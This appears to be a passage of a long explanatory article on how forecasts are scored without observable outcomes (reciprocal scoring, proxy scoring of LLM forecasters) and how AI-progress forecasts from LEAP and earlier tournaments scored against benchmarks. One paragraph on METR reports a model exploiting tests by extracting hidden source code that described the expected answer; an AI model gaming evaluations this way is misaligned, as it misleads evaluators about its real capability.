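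c = αk / (α + π − πk).

This is smaller than k whenever there is a prize for matching and the starting estimate carries any weight. The table uses a shared starting estimate of 2050, a forecaster whose own research points to 2030, and k = 0.5. The last column shows how much the forecaster gains from slightly better research, on a scale where someone who cares only about the truth gains 1.

| What the forecaster cares about | Fraction moved, c | Report | Gain from better research |
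|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 0.50 | 2040 | 1.00 |
| Truth and matching equally | 0.33 | 2043 | 0.89 |
| Matching nine times as much as truth | 0.09 | 2048 | 0.33 |
| Matching only | 0 | 2050 | 0 |

With equal weights, the forecaster moves one third of the way instead of half. A forecaster with no interest in the truth repeats the starting estimate, so their report reflects none of their research. In the first three cases, an organiser who knew c could correct the average report by scaling up its distance from 2050, but c depends on how much people care about being right, which the organiser can't observe.

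The gains in the last column come from the expression (α + πc)²/(α + π), with α equal to 1 in the first three rows. If there were no shared starting estimate, c would be 1 and the expression would be α + π, so a bigger prize would lead to more research, as Karger and colleagues conclude. With k = 0.5, a bigger prize leads to less research. The method does much better when research outweighs the starting estimate. At k = 0.9 and equal weights, forecasters move 82% of the way instead of 90%, and the prize makes better research 65% more valuable to them. Reciprocal scoring therefore suits questions that people can largely settle by looking things up, unlike questions about AI timelines.

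The bottom row of the table is a case of a more general result. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved that output agreement between two people, including versions that reward close answers, always has an equilibrium in which both report the answer that follows from common knowledge alone, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on. In the timeline example, that answer is the 2050 estimate.

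They also proved that if the question asks for an average, suitable payments make step-by-step reasoning lead to this equilibrium. A forecaster who is paid only for matching the others and expects them to be honest should report 2045, because the others' research will probably be less striking than the forecaster's own. If the others have worked this out too, the best report is between 2047 and 2048. Each further round of reasoning halves the remaining distance to 2050.

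Asking for the most likely answer can give worse results. One of Waggoner and Chen's examples can be adapted to a milestone with three possible scenarios. The milestone comes early in one, which has a 40% chance, and late in the other two, which have chances of 35% and 25%. The first forecaster can recognise the early scenario but can't tell the two late ones apart. The second can recognise the 25% scenario but can't tell the other two apart. They win if they both say "early" or both say "late".

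In the 35% scenario, the second forecaster thinks "early" slightly more likely and honestly says so. When the first forecaster learns that the milestone will be late, they think the 35% scenario more likely than the 25% one, so they say "early" because they expect the second forecaster to say it. The second forecaster then does best to say "early" every time. Both now always say "early", although "late" has a 60% chance, and in the 25% scenario both know that "early" is false.

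Waggoner and Chen prove that, without assumptions about who knows what, no method can guarantee anything better than common knowledge. Karger and colleagues make such assumptions, so their result doesn't contradict the theorem. Whether their result applies in practice depends on whether real forecasters behave as if those assumptions held.

### Predicting superforecasters as well as reality

Karger and colleagues' first study compared people paid to match skilled forecasters with people paid to match the outcome. In June 2021, the researchers asked 1,479 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, to forecast ten quantities for the 30th of that month. These included COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. Participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles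 for each quantity. The researchers preregistered their plan and excluded 195 people who rushed, failed comprehension or attention checks, or gave impossible sets of percentiles, which left 1,284. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups and offered five prizes of $100. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes, and in the reciprocal group to those whose forecasts were closest to the superforecasters'. The control group's prizes went to people chosen at random. The table shows the typical participant's squared error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower figures mean more accurate forecasts. The control group's figures are below zero because a few terrible forecasts raised its average.

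| Group | People | Error of the median forecast | Error of all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the first measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups did about equally well (p = 0.40), and both clearly did better than the control group. The two groups didn't clearly differ on any single question. Karger and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a smaller trial almost a year earlier. The methods may still differ in accuracy. When we compare averages instead of typical participants, the Brier group improved on the control group by 0.18 and the reciprocal group by 0.12. Given the sample sizes, the true difference could be anywhere from a slight advantage for reciprocal scoring to a Brier advantage about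 as large as the Brier group's whole improvement over the control group.

On the second measure, the reciprocal group did worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). This measure adds up the squared distances from each of the five percentiles to the outcome, so it rewards forecasters for pretending to be certain. The result therefore can't show that reciprocal scoring makes people less honest about their uncertainty. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as their percentiles and the temperature turns out to be 75, so the squared distances add up to 1,125. If the forecaster had entered 80 degrees five times, the total would have been 125. Quantile loss would have tested the percentiles properly.

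The Brier group's advantage may simply come from giving narrower ranges. The gap between the typical 5th and 95th percentiles was smaller in the Brier group than in the reciprocal group on eight of the ten questions, and the same on the other two. The instructions may have encouraged this by showing the Brier group a narrow forecast beating a wide one with the same median, although they also warned both groups against overconfidence.

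Participants in the reciprocal group seem to have treated predicting the superforecasters as the same task as predicting reality. If they had made a special effort to predict the superforecasters, their forecasts should have been closer to the superforecasters' than the Brier group's were. But the reciprocal group's median forecast was closer on only three of the ten questions, and the Brier group's was closer on the other seven, though the differences were mostly small.

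The treatment group read that superforecasters are known to be very accurate, and that the best way to win was therefore "by being as accurate as possible". The control group read that they should answer as they would if they were talking with friends. Some of the difference between the groups may come from these instructions rather than from the scoring.

Lehmann's more basic criticism is that the study didn't test mutual prediction, because the participants predicted a panel of experts who weren't predicting them in return. According to the paper, the panel competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. This setup favours the method, since honesty is the best strategy for a person who thinks the panel knows everything they know and more. Lehmann would like to see the method tested on skilled forecasters, who may be better at colluding, and on experts with private information, which the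 Prolific participants didn't have about the weather in Sydney.

### Thirteen policies and two teams

The second study did use mutual prediction. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. They asked for forecasts of US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and then for forecasts of deaths if the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies or either of two packages. Specifying immediate adoption avoids the problem with ordinary conditional forecasts about mandates. People worked alone for the first four days. For the rest of the two weeks, they could see and discuss their own team's forecasts. Each person's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median.

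The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of lives saved in 2020 (1 would be perfect agreement). A package of mask distribution, a mask mandate and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first in their combined forecasts, with more than 40,000 lives saved. They expected the package to save fewer lives than its three parts would save separately, which is sensible if masks matter less when people stay at home. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last, with no expected effect in 2020.

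Karger and colleagues take this convergence as a sign that the method gives stable forecasts. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method pays the teams to agree and both teams read many of the same epidemiological models and news reports. The study had no comparison group without the reciprocal payments, so we can't tell whether the payments changed the forecasts, let alone improved them.

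Only the two forecasts of total deaths could be checked against actual outcomes. For 2020, the median forecast was 285,000 and the 95th percentile was 450,000. The actual figure was just under 379,000, above the median but below the 95th percentile. For 2021, the median was about 110,000 and the 95th percentile was 300,000, but deaths that year had already passed 300,000 by the end of September. Two questions can't establish how good the forecasters were, and people who underestimate an epidemic may still rank policies correctly. But the two teams badly underestimated deaths in 2021 even though they agreed closely about policies.

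Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking of the policies with later research. The forecasters put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a study of 114 regions of Europe found that banning gatherings of more than 30 was among the least effective measures. Contact tracing also came near the bottom in both the forecasts and later analyses. The forecasters rated stay-at-home orders the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence that they worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most that US states imposed.

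This explanation may be right, but a difference in definitions could also produce a match, so the comparison can settle little. The later studies also had to estimate what would have happened without each policy, and they disagree with one another. Comparing forecasts with these studies can reveal a wildly wrong ranking, but it can't show whether a mask mandate would have saved 20,000 lives or 5,000.

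After the tournament, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the difference at 15% on average. Seven forecasters gave the reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Five thought they could spot patterns in how people would answer, four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they might have information that the other team lacked.

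Karger and colleagues find these results reassuring, and a 15% change is modest. But the survey showed that the first two of their four worries did occur, among people they had chosen for their skill and integrity. The three who thought they had extra information matter most, because their forecasts were the most likely to improve on what everybody already knew.

### Later comparisons

In a 2025 review, Lehmann calls the two studies' results very promising but reports no replication of either. The closest later test, which Lehmann also describes, is a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on forecasting improbable events. Forecasters scored against a combination of other people's forecasts were more accurate than those offered no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as those scored with the Brier rule. This supports the first study's main finding in a setting a little closer to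 extinction risk.

An older experiment is less encouraging. Court and colleagues (2018) rewarded people for guessing close to the median guess of a film's box-office revenue. The guesses were better than random, but the same people were much more accurate on other films when their pay depended on the actual revenue. Lehmann notes that the other films may have been easier to predict.

Researchers have also tested simple self-resolving markets, which settle bets by the final price instead of the outcome. In an experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), these markets estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary prediction markets. However, many participants failed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed how the two kinds of market differed. In a study of 78 people, Slamka and colleagues (2012) found that three versions did slightly worse than an ordinary market,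 and none of the three beat chance on the yes-or-no questions.

**The ability to predict other people's forecasts may also be a sign of forecasting skill.** A person who can predict what each side of a dispute will forecast presumably understands both sides' arguments. Karger and colleagues discuss a proposal by Scoblic and colleagues (2021), who identified four schools of thought about China and expected the best forecasters to be those who could predict what members of each school would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the people who best predicted others' forecasts in the 2022 existential risk tournament gave lower probabilities of extinction. But without outcomes, nobody can tell whether they were better informed or just closer to the conventional view.

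When questions eventually resolve, researchers can check whether proxy scores predicted accuracy. Karger and colleagues argued in their 2022 paper on existential risk that consensus scores should supplement accuracy scores, and Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) tested this on data from two past tournaments. They used ordinary scores for resolved questions and proxy scores for unresolved ones. Lehmann reports that the combination predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than their records on resolved questions alone, especially early on, when those records were short. But the proxy scores worked extremely well in one dataset and hardly at all in the other, and the paper doesn't explain why.

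*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (Hege and Kutyniok, 2026) applied the same idea to language models, scoring each model's forecasts against a combination of the other models' forecasts. These scores correlated strongly with Brier scores, predicted future performance almost as well, and varied less over time. Combining forecasts by averaging the logarithms of their odds and then extremising the result worked consistently, while simple means and medians sometimes did poorly. Reciprocal scoring uses a median, so this is a reason to test other targets.

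Lehmann thinks comparisons of this kind show nothing about incentives, since nobody paid the human forecasters in past tournaments to match one another. The objection is weaker for a language model whose developer never trained it on a proxy score. Once developers train models on such scores, the models will learn to predict the consensus, and the correlation with accuracy that Hege and Kutyniok found may no longer hold.

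## How are AI forecasts scored when the outcome can be observed?

Some AI forecasts have now resolved, or nearly have, so organisers can apply the Brier score and quantile loss without a proxy for the outcome. How each survey collected its forecasts partly determines what readers can infer about the forecasters from their scores.

### Three points, a whole curve or three percentiles

AI Impacts asks researchers for three points on a cumulative probability curve. Some respondents give the number of years until the chance of reaching a milestone is 10%, 50% and 90%. Others give the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, such as ten or twenty years. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Nobody scores the forecasts, and respondents' pay doesn't depend on accuracy.

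Metaculus asks forecasters to specify a full probability density over possible dates, and scores the forecast by the density's height at the date the event occurs. The forecast therefore covers every date, including dates the forecaster may never have thought about.

LEAP usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which panelists type in or set by dragging points on a chart. The Forecasting Research Institute then fits a curve to each person's answers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It uses a beta distribution if the quantity has both a minimum and a maximum, and a gamma distribution if it has only one of them. Each curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually misses some of the three percentiles slightly.

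The choice of curve matters most in the tails. In 2025, the median expert's quartiles for the best AI score on a mathematics benchmark in 2030 were about 52%, 75% and 93%. Straight lines through those points give a 29% chance of a score above 90%, while one beta curve with the same median gives 22%. If the score turned out to be 95%, the log loss would be 3.33 for the straight lines and 3.80 for the beta curve, although both represent the same forecaster. LEAP avoids this problem by scoring the percentiles themselves and using the fitted curves only to describe the range of opinion.

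For that purpose, the institute combines everyone's curves into one mixture. On questions that asked for percentiles, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the mixture's variation, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other 51%. Murphy and colleagues caution that the mixture isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, because mixing well-calibrated forecasts gives a poorly calibrated one.

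### The wording can move a date by decades

AI Impacts asks for forecasts in two formats, which should give the same probability curve but don't. In its 2016 survey, the median respondent asked for a date gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median respondent asked for the chance of its arriving by then said 30%. The survey assigned each respondent a format at random, so the format probably caused the difference. Its headline dates combine both formats.

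The choice of milestone matters even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but an even chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job that way, so the second date can't logically be later than the first.

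The questions about labour also ask about particular jobs first, including one the respondent expects to be among the last to be automated. This may make respondents think of obstacles they overlook when they consider "every task". Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to notice the contradiction.

These gaps are large compared with the changes that make the news when a new survey comes out. The year given even odds for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, less than a fifth of the gap between the two milestones in 2023. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier, task-based date has received far more attention than the later one. It recommends, with moderate confidence, combining the two and, with very high confidence, showing the range of individual responses. It also notes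 that the headline date depends on the averaging method and the type of curve.

### Why paying for accuracy would not remove the effect

A proper score rewards people for reporting what they believe about the question they are asked. If the wording changes what they believe, both answers are honest. Someone who has never thought about the next 40 years may come to believe 30% when asked for a probability and the equivalent of 50% when asked for a date.

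A payment might persuade forecasters to think harder, but the incentive is small. If careful thought would lead them to 40%, reporting 30% or 50% instead adds only 0.01 to their expected Brier loss. At $10,000 per point of loss, that is a difference of $100, payable in 40 years. Asking the same person both questions would help more, because the organiser could show them the contradiction and ask them to resolve it.

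Accuracy prizes also can't fix a question that forecasters understand differently. LEAP asked what share of lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI teaching tools, but the institute excluded the question from its analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

Background information can shift forecasts too. LEAP told panelists that generative AI assisted about 2% of American work hours, and the median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. A later version of the study behind the 2% figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Given that newer figure, experts who expected the share to grow ninefold would have forecast 37%, while those who expected it to rise by 16 percentage points would have forecast 20%. Both lines of reasoning lead from 2% to 18%, so scoring the forecast in 2030 won't show which one the experts used.

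### How LEAP pays its panel

The panel's first three surveys collected complete forecasts from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. A new survey, with five or six questions, comes out roughly once a month.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey, whatever they forecast. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, not counting time on other web pages. The flat fees come to at most about $227 an hour for the typical expert and $56 for the typical superforecaster.

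People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who decline. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. The institute gives more weight to the underrepresented groups, which barely changes the main forecasts. But weighting can't correct for differences that the institute didn't measure, such as how closely a person follows new models.

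Besides the fees, LEAP offers prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. It scores probabilities with the Brier score, percentiles with quantile loss and single estimates with squared error. Squared error rewards forecasters for reporting the mean, so someone who gives the median or the most likely value can lose points even if their judgement is sound. For some questions without an objective answer, LEAP will use the panel's own later judgement as the outcome.

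Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers could encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Whether honesty remains their best strategy also depends on how LEAP combines scores. Before awarding prizes, the institute uses a mean and a standard deviation to adjust scores for differences in difficulty and scale between questions, but it has not yet published the full method.

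Suppose half the panel gives an event a 10% chance and the other half gives it 30%. If the event happens, their Brier losses are 0.81 and 0.49, which have a standard deviation of 0.16. If it doesn't, the losses are 0.01 and 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Dividing every loss by the standard deviation would make errors count four times as heavily when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes 20% would then minimise

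0.2(1 − r)²/0.16 + 0.8r²/0.04,

which is lowest when r is about 6%. The organiser can prevent this by dividing by a number that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the spread of the forecasts themselves.

### FrontierMath: right about the direction, wrong about the speed

LEAP's first survey asked about FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. It contains hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. When the survey began in the summer of 2025, the best model had solved 19% of the problems. The median expert expected the record to reach 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030.

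The question covers Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark and excludes Tier 4, which has the hardest problems. It resolves to the highest accuracy Epoch AI has reported by the deadline. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will try to have models tested on the April 2025 version. The institute may also adjust or reject a score if there is evidence that a model saw the problems in training.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Models that can solve nearly all of the hardest problems can presumably solve nearly all of the easier ones, so the calculation below assumes a final score of 95% on the first three tiers. For the median expert's 2030 forecast, the quantile losses are

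- 0.25 × (95 − 51.6) = 10.85 for the 25th percentile,
- 0.50 × (95 − 75) = 10.00 for the median,
- 0.75 × (95 − 93) = 1.50 for the 75th percentile,

which average 7.45 percentage points. The table gives the same average for the other forecasts, treating each group's median answers as if they came from one person. Lower is better.

| Forecast | 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | Average quantile loss, points |
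|---|---|---|
| Experts, end of 2027 | 38%, 55%, 70% | 17.7 |
| Experts, end of 2030 | 52%, 75%, 93% | 7.5 |
| Public, end of 2027 | 28%, 38%, 50% | 26.3 |
| Public, end of 2030 | 36%, 50%, 65% | 19.9 |

The ranking is the same whether the final score is 90% or 100%. The experts did better than the public on both dates, and a score of 95% in 2030 would be only slightly above their 75th percentile. Their 2027 forecast was much worse than their 2030 forecast because they gave less than a 25% chance to a score above 70%.

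The experts thus scored better on the later date. FrontierMath scores cannot exceed 100%, so someone who expects steady progress will be roughly right once models have solved nearly every problem, even if they badly misjudged how soon that would happen. Asking when models would pass 90% would have exposed this error more clearly.

The experts also disagreed strongly, which the median doesn't show. About 23% expected a record of at least 90% by 2030, while one mathematician on the panel wrote, "I am deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". Unlike a score of 17.7, such comments show which assumption failed.

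### A Millennium Prize problem, years ahead of schedule

The second survey asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 20% chance that this would happen by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2040.

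AI succeeded in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of how it arrived at the method for Navier–Stokes. The dispute doesn't change the answer to LEAP's question, because Buckmaster's own work on the problem also relied heavily on AI.

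If the question resolves "yes", the median expert's Brier loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 on the 2030 version and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 on the 2040 version. The table also includes the experts' 25th and 75th percentile forecasts.

| Position among experts | Chance by 2030 | Brier loss | Chance by 2040 | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 10% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.16 |
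| Upper quartile | 50% | 0.25 | 81% | 0.04 |

Someone who answered 50% to both versions would lose 0.25 on each, for a total of 0.50, compared with the median expert's 0.80. A straight line between the median expert's two forecasts reaches 50% in mid-2038, almost twelve years after OpenAI's announcement. However, both forecasts concern the same event, and events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance sometimes happen.

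**The official answer depends on the Clay institute.** LEAP's criteria require a credible report from Clay that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. If AI only assisted, a majority of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the result probably couldn't have been produced without it. If Clay makes no such report by the deadline, the question resolves "no", even if the proof is correct.

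Clay's rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and a prize, so a prize for the 2026 proofs is unlikely before late 2028. LEAP requires only a report that a solution exists, which Clay could make sooner. But if Clay says nothing until it awards the prize, the version of the question with a deadline at the end of 2027 could resolve "no". The versions for 2030 and 2040 leave more time. If Clay were still silent at the end of 2030, the median expert's loss on that version would be 0.04 instead of the 0.64 for a "yes". The lower loss would result from Clay's delay and would overstate how well the expert had forecast AI progress.

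### METR's time horizon and a moving measurement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be before models start to fail at it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first estimate how long a skilled person takes to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly by paying people to do them. They then give the tasks to an AI agent and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than the time the model spends on it, since models usually finish much faster than people.

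In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

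The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. That figure is for the 50% horizon, but METR says the trend for the 80% horizon is very similar. If the 80% horizon kept doubling at that rate from 1.5 hours in April, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of December. The table gives the quantile loss of each group's median forecast. For a median, this loss is half the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

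| Group | Forecast | Loss if the record stays at 3.1 hours | Loss if it reaches 11 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.0 hours | 0.05 hours | 4.00 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 0.15 hours | 3.80 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 0.20 hours | 3.75 hours |

The public would have ranked first if the forecasts had been scored in May, but would rank last if the record were 11 hours. The 11-hour record looks much closer to the truth. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. But all three forecasts are so close together that either ranking would be weak evidence of skill.

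**METR has to make several judgement calls before it can report a horizon, including how to treat cheating.** In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the estimate depended heavily on how it detected and counted attempts to exploit the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon would be higher if such runs counted as successes than if they counted as failures.

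The result also depends on the statistical model used to estimate the horizons. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) suggests that METR's 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though any correction from zero to 50% is hard to rule out. A 20% correction would raise the May record from 3.1 hours to 3.7, so the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would have been too low instead of too high.

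METR also changes its tasks as models improve. When it added new tasks in January, it acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. In May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks, and its November update added much longer ones. In the title of the paper behind that update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

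A question writer can fix in advance the set of tasks, the statistical method and how cheating is treated. But before the question resolves, models may become too capable for those tasks to measure their abilities. If the writer instead allows METR's method to change, forecasters must predict METR's decisions as well as AI progress.

### Earlier forecasts missed in the same direction

Like LEAP's forecasters, those in the 2022 existential risk tournament underestimated AI on tests of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of the tournament's accuracy, published on 2 September 2025, covered three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading). Superforecasters had given chances of at most 20.1% to results as good as those that models later achieved. Specialists had given chances more than twice as high on each benchmark, but still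 at most 43.5%.

Treating these as ordinary yes-or-no forecasts would be unfair, because the study took its thresholds from the results. About one time in five, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives less than a 20% chance to a result at least as good as the actual one. But all the percentages were low, which is suspicious. If the benchmarks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would give three chances of 20.1% or less about 0.8% of the time, and three of 43.5% or less about 8% of the time.

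But the benchmarks aren't independent, because one unexpectedly good generation of models would raise all three scores. If the scores were perfectly correlated, the figures would be about 20% and 44%. The three results are therefore good evidence that the specialists understood AI progress better than the superforecasters, but weaker evidence that either group was badly calibrated.

Another question in the tournament had a threshold set in advance. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier losses were 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for specialists, which makes the two groups look almost equally bad. The log losses were 3.77 and 2.45, a difference of 1.32, because the specialists had given the outcome almost four times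 as much probability. In cases like this, the Brier score obscures a difference that could matter a great deal to someone preparing for unlikely events.

LEAP's fourth survey, in late 2025, produced a similar miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The quantile loss on the median 2026 forecast will therefore be at least 0.5 × (33 − 14), or 9.5 points.

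The jump was less dramatic than it sounds. As a reader noted in a comment on the report, the test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leading models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a forecaster's score can depend on whether a model happens to solve one more.

### Does accuracy on near questions carry over to distant ones?

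The simplest argument for trusting good near-term forecasters on long-term questions is that the same beliefs often drive both kinds of forecast. Suppose one expert gave AI a 50% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, another gave it 10%, and AI then solved one in time. A reader who had trusted them equally should now give the first expert about 83% of the weight, because that expert gave the outcome five times as much probability. If the first expert also expects AGI sooner, for the same reasons, the reader should move their own AGI date earlier too.

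It is less clear how far to move the AGI date. The median expert put the even-odds date for a Millennium Prize problem at about 2038 and, in a later survey, the date for AGI at 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. An expert who held both views could respond to the 2026 proofs by keeping the twelve-year gap and moving their AGI date to 2038. They could also keep 2050 and conclude that mathematics is a poorer guide to the rest of human work than they had thought. The Brier loss is 0.64 either way.

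There is some evidence for the second response. Computers can check proofs and test code, which makes it easier to train models on them. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. LEAP's definition of AGI requires high performance in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date AGI arrives could depend on the areas where progress is slowest. This is a reason to give the benchmark results less weight, but not to ignore them, since many experts had expected slow progress in mathematics as well.

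A good general record has been a poor guide to forecasts about AI. In the tournament, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but the specialists did clearly better on the AI benchmarks. The study also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of extinction risk by 2100, so accuracy was little help in choosing between the optimists and the pessimists.

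Murphy and colleagues compared the accuracy of LEAP's public panel members in earlier studies with their LEAP forecasts. The more accurate people tended to expect slower progress on several questions, including the one about the Millennium Prize problems. Giving these people more weight would have moved a forecast further from what happened. The correlations were weak, none stronger than 0.27, and this was only one event. But it shows how a record built on ordinary questions, where little usually changes, can favour people who expect little to change in AI.

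Experts' long-range views have so far moved only slightly in response to faster progress. LEAP asks panelists to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale from 5 to 10, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, before the Millennium Prize proofs, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

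A direct test needs the same people's forecasts for several dates, which LEAP has because many of its questions cover 2027, 2030 and 2040. By early 2031, researchers will be able to check whether the panelists who did best on the 2027 questions also did best on the 2030 ones. The result would be weak evidence about AGI unless they compared different subjects, such as early forecasts of benchmark scores with later forecasts of employment or drug sales. If they used a single benchmark that models have already nearly solved, each panelist's forecasts for the two dates would be mostly the same guess.

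## What happens when a panel's later opinion decides whether an AI forecast was right?

Benchmark scores and official statistics will settle many of LEAP's questions about 2030, but nobody publishes a figure for whether AI progress has been "rapid" or whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to have a panel vote on questions like these. The institute can record the vote even when its subject is a matter of judgement, but forecasters then have to predict how the panel will vote, which may differ from what they think will happen.

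In an earlier experiment, described in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, forecasters predicted what a single researcher would conclude about various claims after about 45 minutes of research on each. Their pay depended on how much more accurate their predictions were than the combined forecast. LEAP forecasters have a harder task because they must predict how hundreds of people will vote years from now, including some who may not have joined the panel yet.

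### Two substitutes for data

Murphy and colleagues describe two ways the institute can produce an answer when no data source exists. One is to wait until the resolution date and ask panelists for their best estimate of the true value, which the institute calls a "nowcast". For example, if nobody repeats the survey that measures how many American work hours involve generative AI, panelists would estimate the 2030 figure, and the institute would score the 2025 forecasts against their combined estimate.

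The other way is to use a consensus metric, which treats the panel's own forecasts as the correct answer. This can reward forecasters straight away, but it compares them with people who know no more about 2030 than they do. A nowcast takes years, but the people who make it will have seen what happened in the meantime.

Murphy and colleagues support nowcasts by citing the reciprocal scoring studies by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in which combined forecasts were accurate. Those studies offer limited support because they could check accuracy only against later measurements, and nobody has measured the quantities that nowcasts estimate.

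None of LEAP's first three surveys used a consensus metric to produce an answer. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues named reciprocal scoring and choice matching as candidates and said the institute was running experiments to help it choose. The institute does not appear to have announced a choice by early December 2026.

The choice also affects nowcasts and votes, because the institute expects to use a consensus metric to encourage honest answers there too. If it rewarded voters simply for matching one another, members of a panel split 55 to 45 would have a reason to move towards unanimity. People who forecast the split in 2025 did not know what incentives the voters would face.

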